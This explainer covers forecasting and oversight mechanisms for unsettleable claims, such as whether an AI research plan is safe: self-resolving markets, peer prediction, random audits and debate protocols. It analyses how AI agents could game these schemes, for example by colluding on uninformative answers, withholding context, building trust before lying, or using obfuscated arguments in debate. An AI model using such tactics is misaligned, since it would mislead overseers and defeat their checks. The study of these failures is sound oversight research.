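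Pair creation keeps the two prices adding up to $1 whichever logic is right, so they don't show the chance of no verdict. An exchange could instead issue three contracts for each dollar: one pays if the claim is established by a fixed date, one if it is refuted by then, and one if neither has happened. In the same example, they would trade at about $0.30, $0.20 and $0.50 if traders lost nothing by waiting. All three would settle on time, and an overseer could use the third price to estimate how likely the question is to stay open.

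### Can anyone use a range?

The most obvious objection is that a range may be almost uninformative. The gap caused by waiting depends only on the length of the wait and the interest rate, so at 50 years it is equally wide for a sound plan and a reckless one. *Imprecise Probability I* treats the gap between bid and ask as a measure of doubt about settlement, but it also notes that the gap widens before a company reports its earnings, because traders fear that someone else knows more. An overseer would first have to remove the cost of waiting, by paying interest or using virtual money, and even then couldn't be sure what the remaining gap meant.

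Ranges can also fail to change with new evidence. Suppose a favourable review is three times as likely for a safe plan as for an unsafe one. If a trader starts with a range of 0.10 to 0.90 for the probability that the plan is safe, one favourable review changes it to 0.25 to 0.96, and five independent ones put the whole range above 0.96. A trader who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 stays there, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 0 or 1. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and pointed out that a trader who starts with a slightly narrower range can learn normally.

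Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin so that nobody else can tell which side is heads. They then write whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 0.50. The coin lands with "X" showing, which means it landed heads if and only if X is true. A person who knows nothing about X, and so has a range from 0 to 1 for it, now has the same range for heads. The range would have widened just as much if "not X" had come up. Philosophers call this dilation. Its defenders reply that the toss has tied the two questions together, but an overseer still can't assume that more information will produce a narrower range.

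Elga's main objection concerns decisions made one after another. Bob, whose range is 0.30 to 0.60, could turn down YES at $0.40 and then NO at $0.50, even though the two together would have cost him $0.90 and paid $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, which Elga has acknowledged, although those rules have odd consequences in other cases. Refusing both matters less in a market, because another trader can buy the pair and make the ten cents.

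The logarithmic rule rewards honest probabilities, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no rule that gives each report a single numerical score can do the same for ranges. An overseer who asks AI traders for a lower and an upper probability therefore can't rely on such a score to keep them honest. Firm offers to buy and sell are better evidence because a trader who quotes too narrow a gap may lose money, though this is less of a deterrent if the contracts never pay out.

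A range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a plan would gain $1 million if it is safe and lose $4 million if it isn't. It is then worth approving when the probability of safety is above 0.80. A range of 0.85 to 0.95 supports approval, and one of 0.30 to 0.60 supports rejection. A range of 0.70 to 0.90 includes the threshold, so the overseer might pay for another review or try the plan on a smaller scale first, whereas a single price of $0.82 would have led to approval. But an overseer who always acts on the lower end of the range will reject nearly everything that is hard to assess, including plans that would have made other systems safer.

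An overseer using a trader ensemble could produce a range more directly by rerunning the market with different starting budgets. In the example of groups A and B, the distribution of money alone could put the price anywhere from $0.35 to $0.65. If every rerun ended near $0.60, the overseer would know that the budgets hardly mattered, but the programs could still share a mistake, which every rerun would repeat.

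## The view that later opinions can stand in for the outcome

Rerunning a market can't expose a mistake that all its traders share, but new information might. Even if nobody ever learns whether a research plan was safe, people who study it next year will usually have more evidence than people who bet on it today. A market could therefore pay today's traders for predicting next year's opinion. This could become Keynes's beauty contest, in which everyone guesses everyone else's guess, so the payment rule matters a great deal.

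### Paying out at the closing price

The simplest rule is to settle each contract at the market's closing price. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, describes a similar rule that makes an outcome final once its contract has traded above $0.99 for a set time.

The last trader can abuse a closing-price rule. Suppose YES stands at $0.60 and the market maker uses the logarithmic rule with b = 100. A trader who pushes the price to $0.99 buys about 419 contracts for $369. If the market then closes, the contracts pay $415, so the trader makes $46 whether or not the claim is true.

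### A market that stops at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, deal with this by hiding the end of the market and giving the last few traders a flat fee. Agents, who can be people or programs, arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has one private clue, and reports a probability that the claim is true. After every report the market stops with a small, fixed probability. The final report then takes the place of the outcome, and everyone except the last k agents receives

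b × [r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))],

where r is the final report, q is the agent's own report and q₀ is the one before it. This is the payment for a true claim and the payment for a false one, averaged with weights r and 1 − r. In contract terms, YES pays r dollars and NO pays 1 − r.

In the earlier example, Ann moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 and Ben moves it to 0.60. Other agents follow, and the market eventually stops.

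| | Final report 0.30 | Final report 0.60 | Final report 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −$25.66 | −$0.24 | +$16.70 |
| Ben | +$15.51 | +$2.26 | −$6.58 |

Ann doesn't know what the final report will be, but if she and everyone after her report honestly, she should expect it to equal her own 0.70 on average, because she would already have adjusted her belief for any change she could foresee. Her expected profit is then $8.23, the same as in a market that pays on the truth.

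### How many agents have to come afterwards

Paying Ann according to the next report would not work, because she could mislead the agent who makes it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the price starts at 0.50 and the first agent's clue leads to a belief of either 0.49 or 0.99. The second agent has almost no information, so it will roughly repeat the first agent's report. If the first agent believes 0.49 and b = 100, an honest report earns about two cents, and a false report of 0.99 earns about $64. If the payment depended on the truth, the same lie would lose $166 on average.

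More agents in between make the lie less useful, because their own clues gradually outweigh it. Srinivasan and colleagues calculate how many are enough:

k > ln[A × B / (8 × (τ × η × (1 − η))²)] / −ln(1 − δ),

with A = ln((1 − η)/η) and B = (1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η). Here η is the smallest probability that any clue can have, whether the claim is true or false. The overlap, 1 − δ, measures how similar the clues look in the two cases, and is 1 for a useless clue and 0 for a conclusive one. Finally, τ is the smallest difference in strength between two clues an agent might receive, measured in log odds.

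If every agent has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, then η is 0.3, the overlap is about 0.92 and τ is about 1.69. The formula gives 5.3, so six further agents are enough. If accuracy varies between 55% and 90%, the formula gives about 1,500, because it covers the case where all the later agents are the weak ones.

The formula does not depend on the current price, which causes a problem near $0 and $1. At $0.99, with six further agents and 70% clues, an agent whose clue favours YES expects $0.21 from reporting honestly and $0.24 from pretending the clue favours NO. The proof relies on a bound that holds only while reports stay between η and 1 − η. The gain from pretending is tiny, and Srinivasan and colleagues also have a version that tolerates small gains and avoids extreme prices.

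Their main theorem says that, with enough further agents, honesty is an equilibrium: nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. It assumes that:

- agents are rational, care only about expected profit, and know this about each other
- they share a prior and know that they do
- different clues lead to different beliefs, so later agents can work out each clue from the report
- the clues are independent once the truth is fixed
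- no clue is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

In the honest equilibrium, each report combines all the clues so far, so the price converges to $1 for a true claim and $0 for a false one. The market therefore converges and is sound without any settlement. But there are other equilibria.

### Two older methods

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores each reviewer's report against another reviewer's instead of using a sequence of trades. Suppose plans are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer judges them correctly 70% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a plan is safe should expect another reviewer to agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The operator converts a "safe" report into that 58% prediction and scores it against the other reviewer's report. With the logarithmic rule and b = 100, an honest reviewer expects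 to earn about $5 more than one who lies, as long as the others are honest. The operator has to know the prior and the reviewers' accuracy to calculate the prediction.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gets this information from the participants. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% call a plan unsafe but the average prediction was 20%, "unsafe" scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and "safe" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. People also earn points for accurate predictions. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group does. The original version needs a large group, but later versions work with two or three people.

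Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and concludes that the evidence for them is sparse and weak. In most tests of the truth serum, the experimenters told people that honesty would maximize their reward but didn't explain the scoring. That worked quite well, but it mostly tests the effect of the assurance, and an AI system trained on the scores would respond to the scores instead.

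### When everyone gives the same answer

The main objection to all these methods is that agents can agree on an answer that has nothing to do with the claim. In the peer prediction example, if every reviewer always says "safe", each earns about $14 more per plan than if they were all honest, and no reviewer can earn more by being the only one to answer differently.

People do find such equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and honest reporting took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. The truth serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

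The self-resolving market handles the simplest case better. If everyone reports 0.90 regardless of their clue, the first agent earns about $37 for moving the price from 0.50, and later agents earn nothing because they don't change it. They would earn more in the honest equilibrium. This works only because every agent's pay depends on the same final report. If each agent's pay depended on the report an even number of steps later, agents could alternate between 0.01 and 0.99 and earn about $450 each.

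It is harder to rule out that agents will answer an easier question than the one asked. Suppose it takes hours to judge whether a plan is safe but only a minute to judge whether it is well written. If each agent judges the writing and assumes that the other reports are about writing too, the market will combine and pay for those judgments just as it would for judgments about safety, because the payment formula contains only the reports.

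Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider methods that calculate pay from reports alone and don't depend on knowing how the clues are distributed. They prove that for any such method, there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting an easily obtained, irrelevant clue than by doing the work and reporting honestly. This is because the irrelevant clue might be just as predictable from other people's reports as the useful one, and it takes less effort to obtain.

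### Whether the last agent knows more

Even honest agents may stop gathering information. A clue that is right 70% of the time is worth $8.23 to an agent when the price is 0.50, but only about $1.60 when it is 0.95. If reading the plan costs $5, nobody will read it at 0.95, and the last agent may know no more than much earlier ones. Traders in an ordinary market also stop reading, but their payment still depends on the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to future work.

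AI agents are also likely to violate the assumption that clues are independent. Suppose ten copies of a model misread the same passage of a plan, and each treats its reading as an independent 70% clue that the plan is safe. The price rises from 0.50 to 0.9998, and the market pays the first copy about $34 for starting the error. If the copies know they all read the passage the same way, only the first one moves the price and it stays at 0.70, which is less extreme but still on the wrong side of 0.50. Adding a thousand more copies doesn't help in either case. Later agents need different training, different tools or new facts to correct the error.

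The last agent receives a flat fee, so it loses nothing by lying and might do so if it has a stake in the plan's approval. The random stop limits this, because agents don't know whether they will be last. If the operator wants to score about 20 agents and needs six more at the end, the market stops after each report with probability 1/26, and each agent has a 79% chance of a scored payment. But if a tenth of the agents are willing to lose money to get the plan approved, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the last agent is one of them and determines everyone's pay.

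The method works best when the reference has some independent reason to be accurate. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people earned money for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They did almost as well as people who earned money for predicting the outcomes. But the superforecasters' own pay depended on the outcomes, so the truth still entered the system through them. (In laboratory tests of self-resolving markets without such a group, simpler designs matched ordinary markets or did slightly worse.)

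### Settling a claim with the evidence traders submit

In a self-resolving market, later agents see the earlier reports but not the reasons for them. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose that traders also submit their evidence, which the market would use to settle the claim.

Their main example is a market on which of two AI models is better at some task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that gets the question right. The market closes once it has K pieces. It then picks the winner by a weighted lottery, in which model A's chance is

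e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + e^(b/τ)),

where a and b are the shares of questions that A and B answered correctly. In this formula τ is a "temperature" that the operator chooses (unrelated to the τ in the previous formula). A low temperature makes the better-scoring model almost certain to win, and a high one makes the lottery close to a coin toss.

The lottery limits any one trader's influence. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m pieces of evidence can change A's chance by at most m/(2τK) by withholding some of them. For example, if K is 100 and a trader holds five of the questions, the most they can change A's chance is 0.025/τ.

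| Temperature | Chance that the market settles for A | Largest change from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5 points |
| 1 | 55% | 2.5 points |

Preventing manipulation therefore conflicts with settling on the right answer, unless the market collects much more evidence than any trader holds. With 10,000 questions, a temperature of 0.01 also limits the change to 2.5 points, and A is almost certain to win.

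The lottery also separates a trader's belief about which model is better from their belief about how the contract will settle, which an ordinary market treats as one. At a temperature of 1, a trader who is certain that A is the better model and expects these test results should pay only $0.55 for a contract on A. The price is a forecast of the settlement, so someone who wants to know which model is better should look at the test results instead. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the evidence is more valuable than the price.

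The market maker uses the logarithmic rule but lowers b when good evidence comes in, which rewards the trader who submitted it. If new evidence lowers b from 100 to 95 when the price is $0.50, that trader earns $3.47 without betting. At $0.95 the expected reward is about $0.99, because there is less left to learn. Lowering b doesn't change the operator's maximum loss. If an outside event settles the claim, traders do best by reporting their true belief and all their evidence. If the evidence settles it, they can gain only a small amount by misreporting their belief or withholding evidence, and the operator can make that amount as small as they like by setting the temperature high enough.

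Those guarantees cover traders who withhold evidence, but not traders who choose which evidence to look for. A trader who has bet on A could generate thousands of questions of a type that A is good at and submit every one. Hossain and colleagues assume traders already have their evidence, and leave the effort of finding it as an open problem.

The settlement rule also gives every piece of evidence equal weight. That is reasonable for comparing two models on a broad task. But 99 routine checks might support the claim "this research plan is safe" while one reveals a serious hidden flaw. At a temperature of 0.1, the market would then settle as "safe" with a probability above 99.99%. An overseer would need a different rule for claims that one counterexample can refute.

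Someone also has to reject false, irrelevant or duplicate evidence. Other traders can't do this reliably, because a trader who holds YES wants the YES evidence accepted. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary markets, where voters who hold contracts may profit from settling them incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this. Anyone can challenge its decision by putting up money and writing a counterargument, and they lose the money if the model upholds its decision. The method therefore still relies on a judge to make the final decision, and it can't correct errors that the judge doesn't recognize.

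Later traders in this market can know more than earlier ones, because they can read everything submitted so far. Ten copies of a model that rely on the same passage would submit duplicates, and the judge should accept only one. But if the copies misread the passage, a judge that is an eleventh copy may misread it too.

### Checking a random sample

An overseer who can settle a few claims properly might not need later opinions to stand in for the outcome. Gao and colleagues suggest randomly checking some reports against a trusted reviewer's opinion and paying a flat amount for the rest.

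Suppose a careful review costs an agent $5 of effort and earns $50 more than a quick glance if it is checked. If unchecked reports earn a flat payment, the agent will review carefully when the chance of a check is above 10%, whatever the other agents do. Now suppose unchecked reports are instead rewarded for agreeing with others, and everyone else is just glancing. If a careful reviewer loses $10 on average by disagreeing with them, careful review is worthwhile only if 50p − 10(1 − p) is more than 5, where p is the chance of a check. This requires checking over 25% of the reports. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction methods they examined never reduces the number of checks needed to secure honesty.

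The same idea works in a betting market. Lehmann points out that a scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a chance that the score will count. The incentive is small, as it was with refunds, but larger stakes can restore it. If the overseer settles a random 5% of claims and multiplies the stakes by 20, Ann gains $673 or loses $1,022 in a market that gets checked, and gets her money back otherwise. Her expected profit is still $8.23. The sponsor could lose up to $1,386 in a checked market, but no more than $69.31 per market on average. Human traders might dislike such large swings, and many couldn't afford them, but programs trading with virtual money needn't have either problem.

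The overseer must choose the sample at random after the reports are in. If agents can tell which plans will be checked, they have no reason to be careful about the others. Somebody must also be able to settle every claim in the pool at some price. A replication that costs $1 million qualifies if the overseer is willing to pay for it occasionally. This requirement excludes undecidable sentences and value judgments on which informed people will always disagree.

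The trusted reviewer also has to know more than the agents, or at least make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues allow for noisy reviews but assume they are unbiased. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agents, the checks will reward those mistakes.

### Carrying a track record over

When nobody can settle a claim, an overseer can still give more weight to traders who did well on other claims. Lehmann describes Full Accuracy Scoring, which combines forecasters' scores on settled questions with a provisional score on open ones, based on how close their forecasts are to the group's combined forecast. In data from two forecasting tournaments, the method identified skilled forecasters better than their past record alone, especially early, when few questions had settled. In one of the two datasets, however, the provisional scores hardly predicted skill. Both tests used questions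 that eventually settled, so they don't show that the method works on questions that never do.

A track record on checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones only if both require the same skill. Suppose two trading programs start with equal money and bet by the Kelly rule on 20 plans whose flaws are easy to check. They favour the same answers and are right 18 times, but one is always 90% confident and the other 70%. The more confident program ends up with 91% of the money. The overseer then uses the market for plans with subtle flaws that nobody can check, on which the more confident program does no better than chance. If that program is 90% confident that such a plan is safe and the other is 70% confident that it isn't, the price is about $0.85. These plans never settle, so nothing corrects each program's share of the money. Random sampling avoids the problem if the sample includes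 subtle plans, but sampling only the plans that are easiest to check does not.

A trader can also build a good record honestly and then use it to mislead the overseer on a claim that matters. If there is a 5% chance that the claim will be checked and a $1,000 penalty for getting caught, lying is profitable on average when getting away with it would earn the trader more than about $53. If the claim can't be checked at all, no penalty is large enough to deter the lie.

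## The view that a claim can be argued to an end

Even if nobody can check a whole claim, one step of an argument about it may be easy to check. Several proposals therefore replace the missing outcome with a game in which two or more players take turns narrowing the claim down, and someone checks what is left.

### Turning a claim into a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh apply this to claims built from "there is" and "for every". No simple payout rule can settle such claims once these phrases are nested deeply enough. In their market, the buyer of a contract plays a game against the seller. The buyer picks an example for each "there is", and the seller picks one for each "for every". When none of these phrases remain, anyone can check the claim because it is about particular numbers, and the contract pays $1 if it is true. They call this a verification-falsification game and adapt it from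 the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

The claim "there are infinitely many primes" means that for every number there is a larger prime. The opponent moves first and names 1,000. The buyer answers 1,009, a quick check confirms that it is prime, and the contract pays. The buyer can answer any number by testing the numbers above it until a prime turns up, and Euclid proved that this search always ends. Checking individual numbers could never confirm the claim itself, but a trader who knows this strategy can make money by buying at any price below $1.

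The order of the moves matters. In the game for the false claim "some number is at least as large as every number", the buyer has to go first. If the buyer names a million, the opponent names a million and one and wins. (A player may name several numbers at once, but that doesn't help here.)

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that the price of every such contract converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. They also proved that the price goes to $1 if some program can win the game for the buyer against every opposing program, and to $0 if some program can do the same for the other side.

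A claim can be true even if no program can be sure of winning the argument for it. One example is "for every program there is a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will never stop", which is true as a matter of logic. To be sure of winning, the buyer needs a method that finds such a number for whatever program the opponent picks. That method would reveal which programs eventually stop, and logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in general. The opponent has no sure way to win either, so the price converges, but the theorem doesn't determine where. Logical induction, the rival approach, would eventually price this sentence near $1, because it has a proof.

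In practice, the price would also depend on the players' skill. An overseer could turn the claim that "for every safeguard there is some attack that no later patch will stop" into a contest. One team proposes a safeguard, another finds an attack, and the first tries to patch it. If the attackers lose, the claim may be false, or they may have missed the right attack. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that one side may need far more resources than the other to make good moves. They suggest a separate market for strategies, so that people reading the contract's price can correct for the difference.

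Many claims don't have this form. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example is "Bob committed the crime", which no future observation will reveal directly. They think people care about this claim because it correlates with things people can observe, such as whether evidence turns up or whether office supplies go missing after someone hires Bob. A market might be able to infer such hidden factors from the prices of observable claims, but nobody has designed such a market, and they think doing so would amount to building an intelligent agent. "This research plan is safe" is more like the claim about Bob than the one about primes.

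### A judge who checks one step

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, can deal with claims like these because it ends with a person's judgment instead of a mathematical fact. It has the same structure as the game about primes. The honest debater can win if there is an opening argument that can be followed, whatever the opponent replies, by a further argument, and so on until the judge agrees.

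The judge may have to check very little. Suppose one debater adds up 1,000 invoices and writes down the running total after each. If the final total is wrong, at least one addition must be wrong. The other debater points to a wrong addition, and the judge checks only that one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge has to read when debaters use this method, called cross-examination. For a calculation with about a million elementary logical steps, 23 bits are enough. Twenty locate the alleged error, and three give that step's two inputs and output.

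In theory, argument can settle a wide range of questions. If a single adviser supplies a proof, a judge with limited time can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two perfect debaters, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even for these problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

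Informal debates can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate in which one AI system defends a large software change while another looks for bugs. They argue about one function, then one step within it, then a library that step relies on, and finally which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

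### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters can solve any problem, including finding any error. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described what can happen when they can't.

Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but finding the factors may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, and has to guess. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on. If reaching the factor takes six guesses, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right.

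Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The problem isn't only theoretical, since such arguments arose naturally in the experiments that Barnes reported.

One remedy is to write out the whole argument instead of narrowing it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially more. But the debaters have to spell out every step in a form that a person could check, which is demanding for a long argument.

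### Betting against the estimates

Prover-estimator debate lets the honest side express uncertainty about where a flaw is. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, marks it as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim directly.

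The procedure works much like a market in which the estimator posts prices and the prover trades against them. Before the last round, the prover's profit depends on how the estimator's price for a claim compares with the price implied by its later prices for the claim's parts. Only the last trade depends on the person's judgment.

In the example of the enormous number, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't profit by picking one range over another. In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have had to guess, and the prover would have survived that round nine times out of ten.

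An honest prover must also be able to win. Suppose it claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support some conclusion, and 66 of them do. A dishonest estimator gives this claim a probability of 0.30 and then has to rate the individual papers. If it rates them honestly, the ratings imply that the claim is true, and the prover profits from the contradiction. To stay consistent with 0.30, it must misrate at least one paper by at least 18 percentage points. The prover can then continue the dispute over that paper. The stakes rise at each level so that catching the estimator late makes up for earlier losses.

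If only 50 of the 99 papers supported the conclusion, the estimator could underrate each of them by 1.4 points without being caught. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The smallest such ρ is about 4 when 66 of the 99 papers agree and 50 when 50 of them do. It is 100 for an argument with 100 steps that must all be right.

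Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about a debate with d levels. If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, with computing power that is a limited multiple of the prover's, that keeps the prover's average payoff to roughly

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1).

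The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. (An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 fixed the error.)

The guarantee requires an estimator whose size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so handling 99 papers in a single split is infeasible. The error rate that the theorem allows also shrinks quickly with depth. With ρ = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires the prover to have a stable argument that it fully understands for all but a few questions in a million.

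The protocol also rejects true claims if every available argument for them is unstable, because it can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it may be common. If "this research plan is safe" means that none of its 100 components has a serious flaw, the obvious argument for it has 100 steps that must all be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

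*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or continues with a subclaim picked at random, with odds that depend on the argument's structure.

Suppose the first debater says that 66 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, when most don't. At most 49 can support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. The second debater doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick from the 66 finds one about a quarter of the time. If the argument has three such levels, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching the lie, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would take 99³, or nearly a million, judgments.

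Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question instead of only on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only way to learn the judge's opinions is to ask for them one at a time.

### Predicting where the judge will end up

Debate usually pits two positions against each other. Hubinger's market making looks instead for an opinion that no argument from any side would change.

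In training, the predictor gives a probability that the judge will answer yes, and the arguer tries to change that probability over several rounds. The judge then reads all the arguments and answers. The predictor's score depends on how well it predicted that answer, and the arguer's depends on how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the overseer keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

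Suppose the prediction is 0.60, and the arguer knows one argument that would raise it to 0.80 and another that would lower it to 0.30. A trader in the same position could buy YES at $0.60, make the first argument and expect to gain $0.20. The trader would instead buy NO at $0.40 and make the second argument, which would gain $0.30. Once no argument can move the price, the trader has nothing left to gain. Training should therefore teach the predictor to give that price immediately.

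For this to work, the arguer has to optimize only for the reward from its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could mislead the judge in one round, correct itself in the next, and earn a reward for shifting the judge's belief both times. Hubinger also suggests letting each new arguer question the previous one to expose lies.

One reader of the proposal thought it could reach only problems in NP, because a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas here the judge has to get from the arguments to the right answer without trusting anyone's summary. Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers to simpler questions. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 7, 12, 5 and 9. The arguer points out that the predictor gives 19 for the first two and 14 for the last two, and that 19 + 14 = 33. If either of the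 predictor's answers for pairs were wrong, the arguer could have shown that in the same way. So if no argument can change any of the predictor's answers, they must be right for pairs, then for fours, and so on. By this reasoning, market making could reach every problem in R, the class of problems that a computer can solve given enough time and memory.

The argument requires every question to lead to simpler ones. Otherwise the predictor could support "7 × 8 = 54" with "54 ÷ 8 = 7", and the second statement with the first. A judge who can check only that the two statements agree would accept both. The predictor might also call plan A safe because it resembles plan B, and plan B safe because it resembles plan A. It could then settle on either the right answers or the circular ones, so the limit wouldn't be unique. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough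 to fit in the transcript.

The judge's opinion can also settle on a falsehood. Suppose a fluent but mistaken argument convinces the judge that an unsafe plan is 90% likely to be safe. If the correct rebuttal depends on statistics that the judge can't follow, nothing will change the judge's mind. The predictor will report 0.90, which accurately predicts the judge's opinion but is a bad estimate of the plan's safety. Hubinger acknowledges that this could happen even after the judge has heard every possible counterargument.

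There may also be no resting point, if the arguer can always find something that changes the judge's mind again. Even if there is one, training might not reach it. Once the predictor gives the final answer immediately, the arguer can't move it and earns nothing. An arguer that varied its arguments at random could keep the predictor uncertain and continue to earn rewards. Hubinger replied that an arguer of the intended kind would ignore how its own habits shape the predictor. The two didn't agree on whether ordinary training would produce such an arguer.

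Another reader asked how such a system would have handled the question "is liberal democracy a good idea?" in 1690, since people have argued about it for more than three centuries since then. If the judge would need far longer to settle on an opinion than for any question in training, the predictor might just report what the judge would think after a few rounds. Hubinger said the result would depend on how the model generalizes, which theory can't yet predict.

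### Paying for the effect on the final decision

The marginal value mechanism, from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's 2026 paper on information markets, extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision. Copies of one AI model take turns, each either adding information or staying silent. After each message, the judge records the decision they would make at that point. At the end, the judge uses everything they have read to estimate how much each message improved the decision, and pays its author that amount minus the cost of the message.

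The delay matters because a true statement can mislead without its context. Suppose a judge thinks a program has a 10% chance of hiding a flaw. Hearing that the program failed a test would raise this to 40%, and then hearing that sound programs often fail the same test would lower it to 20%. If the judge pays the model for the immediate improvement in the forecast under the logarithmic rule, with b = 100, the model earns an average of $31.12 for reporting the test result alone and $4.44 for reporting it with its context. The model therefore earns more by leaving the context out.

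Under the marginal value mechanism, a second copy can add the context that the first left out. Once its estimate is 20%, the judge charges the first copy $4.71 and pays the second $9.15. The first copy would have done better to include the context itself and earn $4.44.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that, in equilibrium, only the first copy speaks, so the judge's opinion settles after a single message. The first copy gives a message that no later copy can profitably add to, given the replies that any addition would provoke. If several messages qualify, it chooses the one that the judge values most on reading it.

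It may still settle on the wrong decision, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with an example. Their example can be applied to a plan that the judge can approve or reject, where the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Given everything the AI model knows, approving the plan is the right choice.

| What the judge has read | Choice that looks better | Cost of the latest message |
|---|---|---|
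| Nothing | Reject | |
| An argument for the plan | Approve | Very low |
| An objection to that argument | Reject | Very low |
| A reply to the objection | Approve | 100 |

If the first copy gives the argument for the plan, another copy will earn a reward by adding the objection. Nobody will answer the objection, because the reply costs 100 and improves the decision by only 1. The first copy predicts this and withholds its argument, so the judge rejects a good plan, even though that argument alone would have led to the right decision at almost no cost.

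Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the mechanism never loses more than the cost of defending the correct information, but they have not done so. In this example, that bound would allow a loss of 100, although even the worst choice loses only 1. The bound would be more useful when a bad choice could lose a lot and the correct information costs little to defend.

### When the judge's opinion is right

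A verification-falsification game can end in a fact that anyone can check. The other three methods, if they end at all, end in a judge's opinion after hearing the arguments. That opinion is sound only if the judge is right about the last claim they have to assess and the honest side can find the arguments that lead to that claim.

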